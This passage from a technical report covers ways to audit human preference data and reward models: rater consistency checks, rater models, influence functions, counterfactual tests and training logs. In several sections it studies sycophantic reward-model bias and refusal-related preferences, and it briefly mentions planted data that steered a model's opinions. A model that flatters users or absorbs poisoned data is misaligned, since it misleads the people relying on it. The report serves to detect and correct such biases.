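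Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that inconsistency averages out over many ratings. They reply that systematic effects don't, and the reactor prompts support this. Another is that the raters were simply inattentive. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that the wording and type of content affect how often inconsistencies occur. Inattention still seems a natural explanation for some cases, such as the rating of 47 for an answer that only repeated the user's words.

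A more technical objection is that existing preference models already allow for inconsistency. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, can represent a rater who chooses one answer 75% of the time and the other 25%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. But they worry that even a richer noise model would treat a weak preference, a missing preference and a reaction to wording as the same kind of variation, when each calls for a different remedy.

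Repeated comparisons can't easily separate a weak preference from random guessing. A rater who prefers agreeable answers 60% of the time will make the same choice twice in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of repeated comparisons, compared with 50% for a rater who chooses at random. It would take about 2,500 repeated comparisons for that difference to equal two standard errors. An operator who removed everyone with a consistency score near 50% could therefore discard raters with real but weak preferences.

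The practical objection to these checks is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Testing different wordings as well brings the typical extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study, with retests after one to two weeks and interviews with raters, adds 50% or more. Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, so screening raters on them in advance would be cheaper but would probably not help much. For the repeated items, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people don't remember their first answer.

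They also recommend swapping the order of the answers, although they didn't test this. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both before and after the swap may be influenced more by position than by content.

One objection is that human preferences may become less important because developers now train models partly on tasks that a program can check. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They concede that it is not yet known how common unstable ratings are in other datasets or how they affect finished models.

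Even perfectly consistent ratings may not measure what the operator intended. One rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both would pass every repeat test. A rater who always scored comments in African American English too harshly would also pass.

### Modelling each rater

Statistical models of raters can reveal stable differences between them. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing the right labels:

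1. Treat the majority label for each item as provisionally correct.
2. Make an error table for each rater, showing how often they choose each label when the provisional answer is "toxic" and when it is "harmless".
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability that each item is toxic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method produces these error tables for two raters, and estimates that 20% of comments are toxic.

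| | Calls a toxic comment toxic | Calls a harmless comment toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90% | 40% |
| Lenient rater | 60% | 5% |

Before anyone labels a comment, the odds that it is toxic are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If only the strict rater calls it toxic, the odds become

0.25 × (0.9 / 0.4) × (0.4 / 0.95) = 0.24,

which is a probability of 19%. If only the lenient rater calls it toxic, they become

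0.25 × (0.1 / 0.6) × (0.6 / 0.05) = 0.5,

or a probability of 33%. A simple vote would treat both cases as ties, but the lenient rater's "toxic" is stronger evidence because they rarely use the label for a harmless comment.

The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. A shared habit breaks this assumption. Suppose four raters label 100 comments. Three of them mislabel the same 20 harmless comments in African American English as toxic, and the fourth labels every comment correctly. The majority calls 60 comments toxic, while the fourth rater calls only 40 toxic. The error tables would then show three perfect raters and one who misses a third of all toxic comments, so the method would give less weight to the only accurate rater.

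Mixed-effects models treat the raters as a sample from a population. They estimate the average effect of some feature of an answer, as well as how much that effect varies from person to person. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, fitted such a model to Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons that identifies the rater behind each choice:

The probability that rater a prefers answer A is sigmoid(α + β_a z + γℓ), where β_a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ.

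Here α is a constant, z measures how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. A large τ means raters disagree about the feature. τ was largest, at 0.42, for paragraphs as opposed to bulleted lists, and no other feature exceeded 0.22. Most people preferred lists, but by the model's estimate 18% leaned towards paragraphs. If raters' preferences are normally distributed with spread τ, that 18% implies an average effect β of about −0.38.

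Rasch models, which come from educational testing, separate a rater's severity from the properties of the item. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version in which the log-odds of choosing one point on a rating scale over the point below it equal

comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that point.

A "severe" rater here needs more evidence before calling something hateful. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that if the model fits, each rater only needs to be consistent, not to agree with the others, because the model can allow for their severity.

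Sachdeva and Boudol fitted their model to answers from nine language models acting as raters, and found a fault that the agreement score didn't show. On a question about violence, the language models' α was 0.758, well above 0.67, but the scale's thresholds were out of order. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", but the scale didn't consistently work that way on this question.

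A single severity score per rater would not show that a rater is strict about some posts and lenient about others, as Sap and colleagues' raters were. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fits a separate Rasch model to the posts about each of eight social groups, so each rater gets eight scores for their tendency to label posts as hateful.

A related test, differential item functioning, compares how two groups respond to an individual item after matching people on their overall tendencies. Suppose group A is 75% lenient raters and 25% strict ones, judged by their labels on other comments, and group B has the reverse mix. Suppose also that the following shares of raters label two comments "toxic":

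| | Lenient raters | Strict raters | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comment, group A | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| First comment, group B | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Second comment, group A | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Second comment, group B | 50% | 86% | 77% |

The groups differ by 20 points on the first comment only because group B has more strict raters; equally strict raters in the two groups respond to it in the same way. On the second comment, the groups differ even among equally strict raters. The odds of choosing "toxic" are 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B among lenient raters, and 1.5 and about 6 among strict raters. Both comparisons give an odds ratio of 4, and the Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard test for such differences, combines them into a single estimate.

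Differential functioning doesn't establish which group is right, and Graziotin (2020), in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, notes that it doesn't necessarily indicate bias. Group B might recognise a slur that group A doesn't know, or might misread a friendly expression. Someone has to read the comment and ask raters from both groups what they understood by it. If both groups make the same mistake, the test shows no difference.

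### Planting matched items

An operator can detect a bias that every rater shares by comparing the scores given to two items instead of the scores given by two raters. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed 267. One team trained an automated essay scorer on marks from human scorers, and suspected that irrelevant features of the essays influenced those marks. An engineer on the team proposed using a tool to paraphrase essays in the style of another social group without changing their content. The team would mix the paraphrases into the scorers' ordinary work and check whether the scores changed.

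The engineer was describing a hypothetical tool, and Holstein and colleagues don't report a trial. But in the survey, 68% of respondents said that tools for simulating such changes would be at least "very" useful.

A basic test would randomly assign each scorer one of the two versions of an essay, so that nobody sees both and notices the match. Detecting small effects would require many scores. If scores for an essay have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a quarter-point difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level requires about 250 scores for each version. The operator can spread these across many essays, which also prevents one odd paraphrase from determining the result.

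Changing only the irrelevant trait is difficult. A language model can write the paraphrase, but it may also correct mistakes or make the argument clearer. One safeguard is to have the model paraphrase the essay twice, once in the original style and once in the other. People who know both styles should then check that the two versions deserve the same mark. Scorers are measured against that judgment, so an error in it would make fair scorers look biased or biased scorers look fair.

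The same design could measure raters' preference for agreement more directly than Sharma and colleagues' correlations did. The operator would show raters two answers about whether muscle can turn into fat, one accurate and one not. The prompt would have two versions, one from a user who believes that it can and one from a user who believes that it can't. The answers would be the same in both versions and wouldn't mention the user's belief, so warmth, length and accuracy couldn't explain a change in raters' choices. If the accurate answer won 85% of comparisons when it matched the user's belief and 70% when it contradicted it, the 15-point difference would be the effect of agreement.

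### Searching for unexpected preferences

A planted item tests only a trait that someone already suspects. Movva and colleagues' method, called WIMHF after their paper's title, searches a set of comparisons for preferences that nobody specified in advance. It has three steps:

1. Find how the answers differ. A text-embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the method subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences. About four are active for a typical pair.
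2. Describe the differences. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its measured values.
3. Relate each difference to people's choices. A logistic regression estimates how the feature changes an answer's chance of winning:

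P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + βz + γℓ).

This is the mixed-effects formula with one β for everyone. The ℓ term controls for length, because people often prefer longer answers and many other features are correlated with length. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into an average change in win rate.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Using all the features together, they predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that learned from the full text. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the readable features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. They don't describe the rest of what the reward model learned, which could include other biases.

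The features also matched many of the reasons people gave. Some raters in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, which the method never used. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

The preferences varied widely between datasets. The table includes LMArena, a site where users vote between models' answers, and HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic.

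| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
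| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

HH-RLHF's raters preferred refusals to harmful compliance, while LMArena's users voted heavily against refusals. Movva and colleagues read examples with a strong refusal feature and found that LMArena users had often rejected a correct refusal in favour of unsafe content. Mixing the two datasets would therefore train a model on contradictory preferences about safety.

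They then tried a simple repair, training one reward model on the original LMArena votes and others after reversing the votes on pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% after 1,000 reversals. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the rest of the test, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

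The repaired reward model still got more than half the safety questions wrong. Reversing votes also replaces the users' judgment with the operator's. That is easy to defend when users chose dangerous instructions, but harder when they voted out of annoyance at an unnecessary refusal. Because the method identifies individual pairs, the operator can read them before deciding which votes to reverse.

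Reading the pairs also matters because the method finds correlations and can't establish why people chose as they did. Community Alignment shows a 34-point penalty for sustainability, but when Movva and colleagues looked at examples, the answers seemed to be losing because sustainability had little to do with the question. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely as an explanation, since 75% of the raters identified as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model might still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant. Testing whether particular votes caused this requires other tools, such as influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model.

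The method could easily miss sycophancy. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user believes, but the embeddings cover only the answers. An answer that begins "You're right" is recognizable on its own, but one that just repeats the user's mistake may look like any other statement. Leaving out questions with correct answers also removes many cases in which agreeing with the user is clearly wrong.

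If the answers never differ on something, the votes can't show what people prefer about it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but generated the answers differently. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values, so its answers differed more in substance, such as whether they discussed social justice.

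The first two steps of the method use no votes, so an operator can run them before paying any raters. If both answers in every pair flatter the user, the operator can add blunter ones and then learn from the votes which kind people prefer.

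## Tracing a model's behaviour back to particular feedback

Votes in Community Alignment went against answers that emphasised sustainability, but an operator can't tell from the votes alone whether a reward model learned to penalise such answers, or whose votes caused it to. To find out, the operator has to connect the feedback to the trained model.

### Retraining without a rater

The most direct method is to train two copies of the same starting model, one on all the feedback and one without a particular rater's contributions. The operator then compares the copies on a probe set, a fixed set of test inputs that reveals a given leaning and is not used in training. Because the copies share a starting point, leanings the model already had can't by themselves explain a difference.

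Statisticians have long done the same with single examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines an example's leave-one-out influence as the change in the model's loss on a test case when the example is left out of training. Measuring this for all n examples requires training n + 1 models, or 15,001 for a set of 15,000 comparisons. Leaving out whole groups of raters requires training far fewer models.

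*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice* (2023) reports such a test with a model that locates objects in images. Four groups of people had drawn the boxes it learned from, and the researchers left out each group's boxes in turn. The model did best without the largest group, even though only 61.6% of the annotations remained. Its average precision was 44.1, compared with 42.4 to 43.1 without one of the other groups. The researchers suggest that less precise annotators had added noise. But the groups had labelled different numbers of images, and there is only one score for each group, so chance could explain a gap of one point.

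Leaving out a group's ratings changes the amount of data as well as its source. An operator can control for this by training another copy of the model with the same number of ratings removed at random. Ali and colleagues avoided the problem by using equal numbers of ratings from each group, and they repeated each comparison on seven models. The effects appeared only in the quality that people had rated. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

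Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested the effect of leaving out most raters. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 57,750 comparisons from all 1,394 raters in PRISM. They trained another only on comparisons from a panel of 145 of those raters, chosen by a lottery that matched the panel to US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. Both copies went through 3,538 updates. GPT-5.2 then ranked their answers to 3,000 questions against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. The model trained on the panel's comparisons beat the one trained on all raters' comparisons 61.8% of the time.

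Representativeness seems to account for only part of this gain. Sana and colleagues trained a third copy of the model on everyone's feedback, weighting each rater by their chance of being drawn. This gives the same training objective as averaging over every panel the lottery could produce, yet the resulting model beat the full pool's model only 52.0% of the time. The panel they drew may have been lucky. Making about 20 passes over a small dataset, instead of two over a large one, may also have helped, although the panel's model still ranked first when trained for fewer steps. Drawing several panels of 145 raters without quotas would show how much of the gain came from matching the population.

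Removing raters one at a time can miss a bias that many of them share, because the remaining raters still teach it to the model. If a labelling firm's raters all score harshly, for example, the operator has to leave out the whole firm. When every rater shares the bias, no selection of the existing ratings will remove it.

Retraining on old data also misses some of a rater's effect when the model helps to choose what people label next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one item from such a loop can change all the data that comes after it. Suppose a rater's early labels lead a comment filter to stop showing reviewers a certain kind of comment. Deleting those labels won't supply the reviews that other people would have given those comments. To measure the full effect, the operator would have to run the loop again without that rater.

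### How much identical runs differ

Two copies of a model trained on the same feedback will still differ by chance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. The models gave clearly different scores to the same short answer about who created Superman.

An operator can measure this variation by repeating the original training and changing only the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In that project, variation between runs was roughly twice the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions, which is the uncertainty researchers usually report. Sana and colleagues' 95% interval of 60.2% to 63.4% comes from resampling the questions, so it doesn't include the variation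 that new training runs or new panels would add.

The number of extra runs grows quickly. Suppose a filter wrongly flags some harmless comments in African American English, and the rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point effect, the operator needs about 16 runs with a firm's ratings and 16 without. Testing 20 firms takes 336 runs, even if all the tests share 16 runs on the full data.

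An average over these runs can hide how much the effect of removing an example varies between them. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two suspect data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by one point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect, so the average gain is the same. An operator who will retrain only once is sure of a gain from removing the first, but one who will train many copies and keep the best should remove the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) found examples whose removal barely changed a model's average output but made the output vary much more from run to run.

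### Influence functions

Because retraining for every example is usually impractical, researchers often estimate the result instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the usual tool, the influence function, to work in robust statistics from 1974. It estimates how the finished model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a comparison d, the effect on a reward model's validation loss is

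influence(d) = −∇L_val(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d; θ*).

Here θ* stands for the trained parameters, and the formula has three parts:

- ∇ℓ(d; θ*) is the gradient of the loss on comparison d. It gives the direction and strength of that comparison's push on each parameter.
- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss, or how firmly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push into a movement, which is small where the data hold firmly.
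- ∇L_val(θ*) is the gradient of the loss on a trusted validation set. It shows whether that movement makes the model better or worse by the operator's standard.

A positive result means that giving the comparison more weight would increase the validation loss, so the comparison is harmful by that standard. A negative result means it is helpful.

As a one-parameter example of the calculation, suppose a filter learns only θ, the toxicity score for a certain kind of comment. Nine raters score these comments 0.2 and one scores them 0.8. A trusted expert scores them 0.1. If the loss for a rating y is (θ − y)²/2, training on the ten raters' scores sets θ to their average, θ* = 0.26, and the curvature H is 1.

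The gradient for the high rating is 0.26 − 0.8 = −0.54, and the gradient of the validation loss is 0.26 − 0.1 = 0.16. The influence is therefore −0.16 × 1 × (−0.54) = 0.086, so the high rating is harmful. Each rating of 0.2 has an influence of −0.16 × 0.06, or about −0.01, and is slightly helpful. If the trusted score were 0.5 instead, with the same raters and filter, the validation gradient would be −0.24 and the high rating would be helpful, with an influence of −0.13.

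The formula also predicts the effect of retraining without a particular rating. Removing one of ten ratings reduces its weight by 0.1, so θ should fall by 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.054. Retraining actually lowers θ by 0.06, from 0.26 to 0.2.

The operator can estimate the effect of removing a group of raters by adding up the predictions for their individual ratings, but the error grows with the size of the group. If three of the ten raters had answered 0.8, θ* would be 0.38. The predicted fall from removing all three is 3 × 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.126, while the actual fall is 0.18.

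Neural networks add further errors. The standard derivation of influence functions assumes that training finds a single best set of parameters, but large networks don't have one. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* cites work by Bae and colleagues showing that, in practice, influence functions can track something other than the result of retraining without an example. In partial defence of influence functions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, when training runs long enough, they approximate a method that needs more computation and follows an example's effect through every update. This proof doesn't require a single best solution.

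The scores also vary between runs. Panda and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and changed only the order of two images. The same image received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Their alternative measures the effect of suspect data at each update within a single run, then calculates how easily a statistical test could tell updates with the data from updates without them. They used it to find planted examples that steered the opinions of Llama 3.1 8B.

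### Finding biased comparisons

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores can identify biased labels in preference data. They made biased versions of a set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one version, they reversed 6.56% of the raters' choices to favour longer answers. In another, they reversed 4.17% to favour more sycophantic answers, as scored by two language models. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on each version.

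This model had about 42 million adjustable parameters, so its full Hessian would have nearly two quadrillion entries. Min and colleagues used an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compressing the gradients took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

The validation set determined which bias the scores could detect. Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the rater had chosen the shorter answer to detect length bias, and 171 comparisons in which the rater had chosen the less sycophantic answer to detect sycophancy. The AUC was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods.

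An AUC of 0.711 leaves many false alarms when biased labels are rare. About 626 of the 15,000 sycophancy labels were reversed. If the scores of reversed and untouched labels both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the untouched labels would catch about 31% of the reversed ones. Roughly 190 of the more than 1,600 flagged labels would then be reversed ones. Some of the others would probably be wrong too, because the original raters made mistakes.

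Min and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the original data, without reversing any labels. They had people check the 100 comparisons that the length test scored as most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

| | Rater's choice wrong | Rater's choice right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence score | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The errors were clearly concentrated among the 100 labels that the scores flagged, but 38 of those labels were correct. Reversing all 100 automatically would fix 47 and spoil 38. One likely reason correct labels were flagged is that the validation set contained only cases where the shorter answer won. A comparison in which the longer answer was truly better also pushes the reward model away from preferring the shorter answer in those cases, so it can look harmful. People should therefore read the flagged comparisons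 before changing their labels.

The trusted set can be small. Min and colleagues could still detect the bias with only 50 validation comparisons. But the set has to resemble the training data. When they took it from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620. The set also has to target the suspected bias, since the full validation set worked less well than the set of short winning answers. An operator who doesn't know which bias to look for would first need something like Movva and colleagues' search for unexpected preferences.

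Influence scores could also help raters improve. In a simulation, Min and colleagues had a non-expert, "Bob", label 8,218 pairs of answers using the wrong weights for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. An expert, "Alice", labelled only 432 pairs. Adjusting Bob's weights according to the influence scores raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%. However, both raters were formulas that used the same underlying scores for every answer. Real raters may disagree about which answer is correct as well as how much correctness matters.

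### Testing a reward model with paired answers

An operator can look for a bias in a finished reward model without knowing where it came from. The method resembles the planted essays in rater audits, except that the reward model scores both versions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

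For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. To exaggerate jargon, for example, the model turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A second rewrite then removed the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better.

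They calculated skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration, the share in which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model could match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people choose the exaggerated version in 50 of 100 pairs and the reward model scores it higher only in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

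Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across four reward models and the five features. It was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the models favoured much more often than people did. The models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually liked structure too, so miscalibration for structure was only about 15%. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but three commercial language models acting as judges favoured them in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

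Some of the measured disagreement comes from the small number of human judges. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer in each pair. A majority of three judges will choose that answer only 65% of the time, so a reward model that always identified the more popular answer would still have a miscalibration of 35%. The gap between the overall skews is more reliable here, because these chance disagreements tend to cancel out across pairs.

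To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. Raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

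The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the test doesn't by itself show amplification, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. Skew is how often one answer scores higher than the other, however small the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned a 65.5% preference exactly would score structured answers 0.64 higher. If two answers differed only in structure, it would score the structured one higher every time, giving a skew of 100%. An operator can test for amplification by converting each score gap into a predicted probability and comparing that with the share of raters who chose the answer with the feature.

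The imbalance in the training data is also only a correlation. Raters may have chosen answers with jargon because those answers were more accurate. A more direct test would be to balance the comparisons on one feature, retrain, and see whether the skew disappears.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added new comparisons, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer the rater had rejected, and kept the rater's chosen answer as the preferred one. After further training on these and some ordinary comparisons, average miscalibration fell by 6.9 percentage points, to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, though the paper also gives this reduction as 10.6. Scores on the original RewardBench test barely changed.

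The average hides large differences between features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The extra training always pushed against the feature, even where the reward models didn't favour it more than people did. For example, the reward models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people, and the new comparisons widened that gap. This made them worse at matching people's preferences, but it might be an improvement if the goal is accuracy. The test can't show whether it was, because many of its questions were matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy.

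The experiment shows that new comparisons can change a reward model's leanings. It doesn't prove that the original comparisons created them, because a reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text.

### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to continue text, before anyone rates its answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether biases from this stage persist in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

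They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. One developer had trained a Llama version and a Gemma version of a reward model on the same comparisons. The Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest.

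Published reward models can differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training, then narrowed. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing roughly a third of the way through training and never closed.

More feedback narrowed the gap between reward models based on Llama and Gemma, while the choice between two collections of comparisons made little difference. The gap largely disappeared after around 100,000 comparisons, though reward models based on Qwen still differed from both at that point. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings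 as well.

The starting models were instruction-tuned versions that had already learned from human feedback, so the inherited difference could have come from previous raters. Christian and colleagues checked the versions from before that tuning and found the same pattern in their word probabilities, which means at least part of the difference existed before the feedback. The tests used mostly one-word answers, though, and we can't tell from a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" how a reward model would score two long replies to someone asking for advice.

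The operator can help to separate these sources by training each base model on each set of feedback and comparing the results. The hypothetical table below shows how often each of four reward models gives a higher score to an answer that agrees with the user than to one that corrects them.

| | Feedback from pool X | Feedback from pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 70% | 60% |
| Base model B | 55% | 45% |

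Switching from pool Y to pool X adds 10 points with either base model, and switching from base model B to A adds 15 points with either pool. An operator who had trained only A on X and B on Y would see a gap of 25 points and couldn't tell how much of it came from the pool and how much from the base model. If the bottom right figure were 55% instead, the choice of pool would matter only for base model A, and no single number would describe the effect of the feedback. Each cell needs several runs, since random seeds could produce some of these differences.

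In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a treatment has a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". They trained two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and separately on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. Results varied somewhat between seeds, but not enough to change that finding. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on the same two datasets showed a similar pattern.

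The instruction data consisted of example answers, and comparisons from raters might have a different effect. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as pretraining text, so the text may not account for everything they kept. Feedback can also change a particular behaviour even when the base model largely determines the overall pattern. Ali and colleagues' models, for example, differed in toxicity and emotional awareness when only the feedback changed.

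Crossing base models with feedback can reveal an effect of the base model only where the base models differ. If two companies pretrain on much the same web text, both models may begin with the same tendency to agree with users, and the table would show no effect of the base model. The operator can check for this by testing each base model before it receives any feedback, then training it on comparisons in which agreement and correction win equally often. A tendency that is present before any feedback and remains after balanced feedback probably came from pretraining.

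Influence scores can't show whether a reward model's leaning came from the feedback or from its base model, because they rank only the comparisons in the feedback. Some comparison will always score highest, even if most of the leaning came from the base model. Before blaming the raters behind the highest-scoring comparisons, the operator should retrain without those comparisons, using several random seeds, and check how much of the leaning remains.

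## Measuring human influence while training runs

The effect of each person's feedback is easier to measure during training than to reconstruct after the model is finished. An operator can save the model before each round of feedback, continue training one copy with the new feedback and another without it, and compare the two. A log of who did what lets the operator connect any difference to particular people and decisions.

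### Logging every intervention

Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023), in *FeedbackLogs*, offer a template for such a log. It opens with a description of the data, the model and the performance measures, and closes with the same description after all the changes. In between is a record of each consultation: whom the developers asked and why, what that person saw, what they answered, which changes the developers considered and what each change did. An entry for a comment filter might look like this:

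| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Round and saved copy | Round 7, starting from copy 6 |
| Author | Operator A |
| What the author had seen | 40 comments with the filter's scores, plus validation accuracy |
| Feedback | The filter is too harsh on swearing between friends |
| Change | Add 300 friendly comments that contain swearing, labelled harmless |
| Rejected alternative | Reduce the weight on swear words |
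| Effect | To be completed after the comparison |

The third field matters because people who see a model's estimate partly repeat it, as participants using sliders did in Daee and colleagues' study. This field can also reveal leading questions. The fifth field should list every part of the training that changed, since one piece of feedback can alter both the data and the loss function, as Chen and colleagues point out.

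Software such as Zhang and colleagues' dashboard can fill in some fields automatically, but someone still has to write down the reasons.

Barker and colleagues recommend trying changes one at a time where possible, to separate their effects, but their demonstration illustrates why the operator should also test changes together. A hypothetical regulator requires an image classifier to get at least 50% of a set of difficult vehicle pictures right. The classifier starts at 34%, and no single change gets it to 50%, but two together raise it to 55%. A bias can build up in the same way, from changes that each look harmless.

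### Branches from the same saved copy

A saved copy should include both the model's parameters and the training algorithm's internal state, such as the running averages it uses to set the size of each update. Without that state, a branch may not continue as the original run would have. The operator starts three branches from each copy.

The main branch trains on the new feedback as planned. The control branch trains without the feedback under study, but for the same number of updates on similar material, because extra training can change a model whatever the data contains. In Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one model refused 87% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79% after. The test used only 35 requests, so the drop could be noise, but other researchers have found the same side effect. Kaplan therefore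 compared models trained on harmful advice with one trained on correct answers to the same questions, rather than with the original model.

In the third branch, a second operator starts from the same copy, with the same instructions and the same information on screen, and makes their own decisions. If both operators move the model the same way relative to the control, the likely cause is something they share, such as the instructions, the tool or a common opinion. If only one does, that operator's judgment probably contributed. Determining which of them is biased still requires the reference standard.

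The operator scores all three branches on a probe set and on test data labeled by independent raters, who don't share the labeling habits of the raters who produced the training data.

Saved copies of the model from earlier training stages also help, because a bias may predate the feedback blamed for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on every major stage of three openly documented models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the sycophancy scores for one of them, OLMo 3.

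| Test | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
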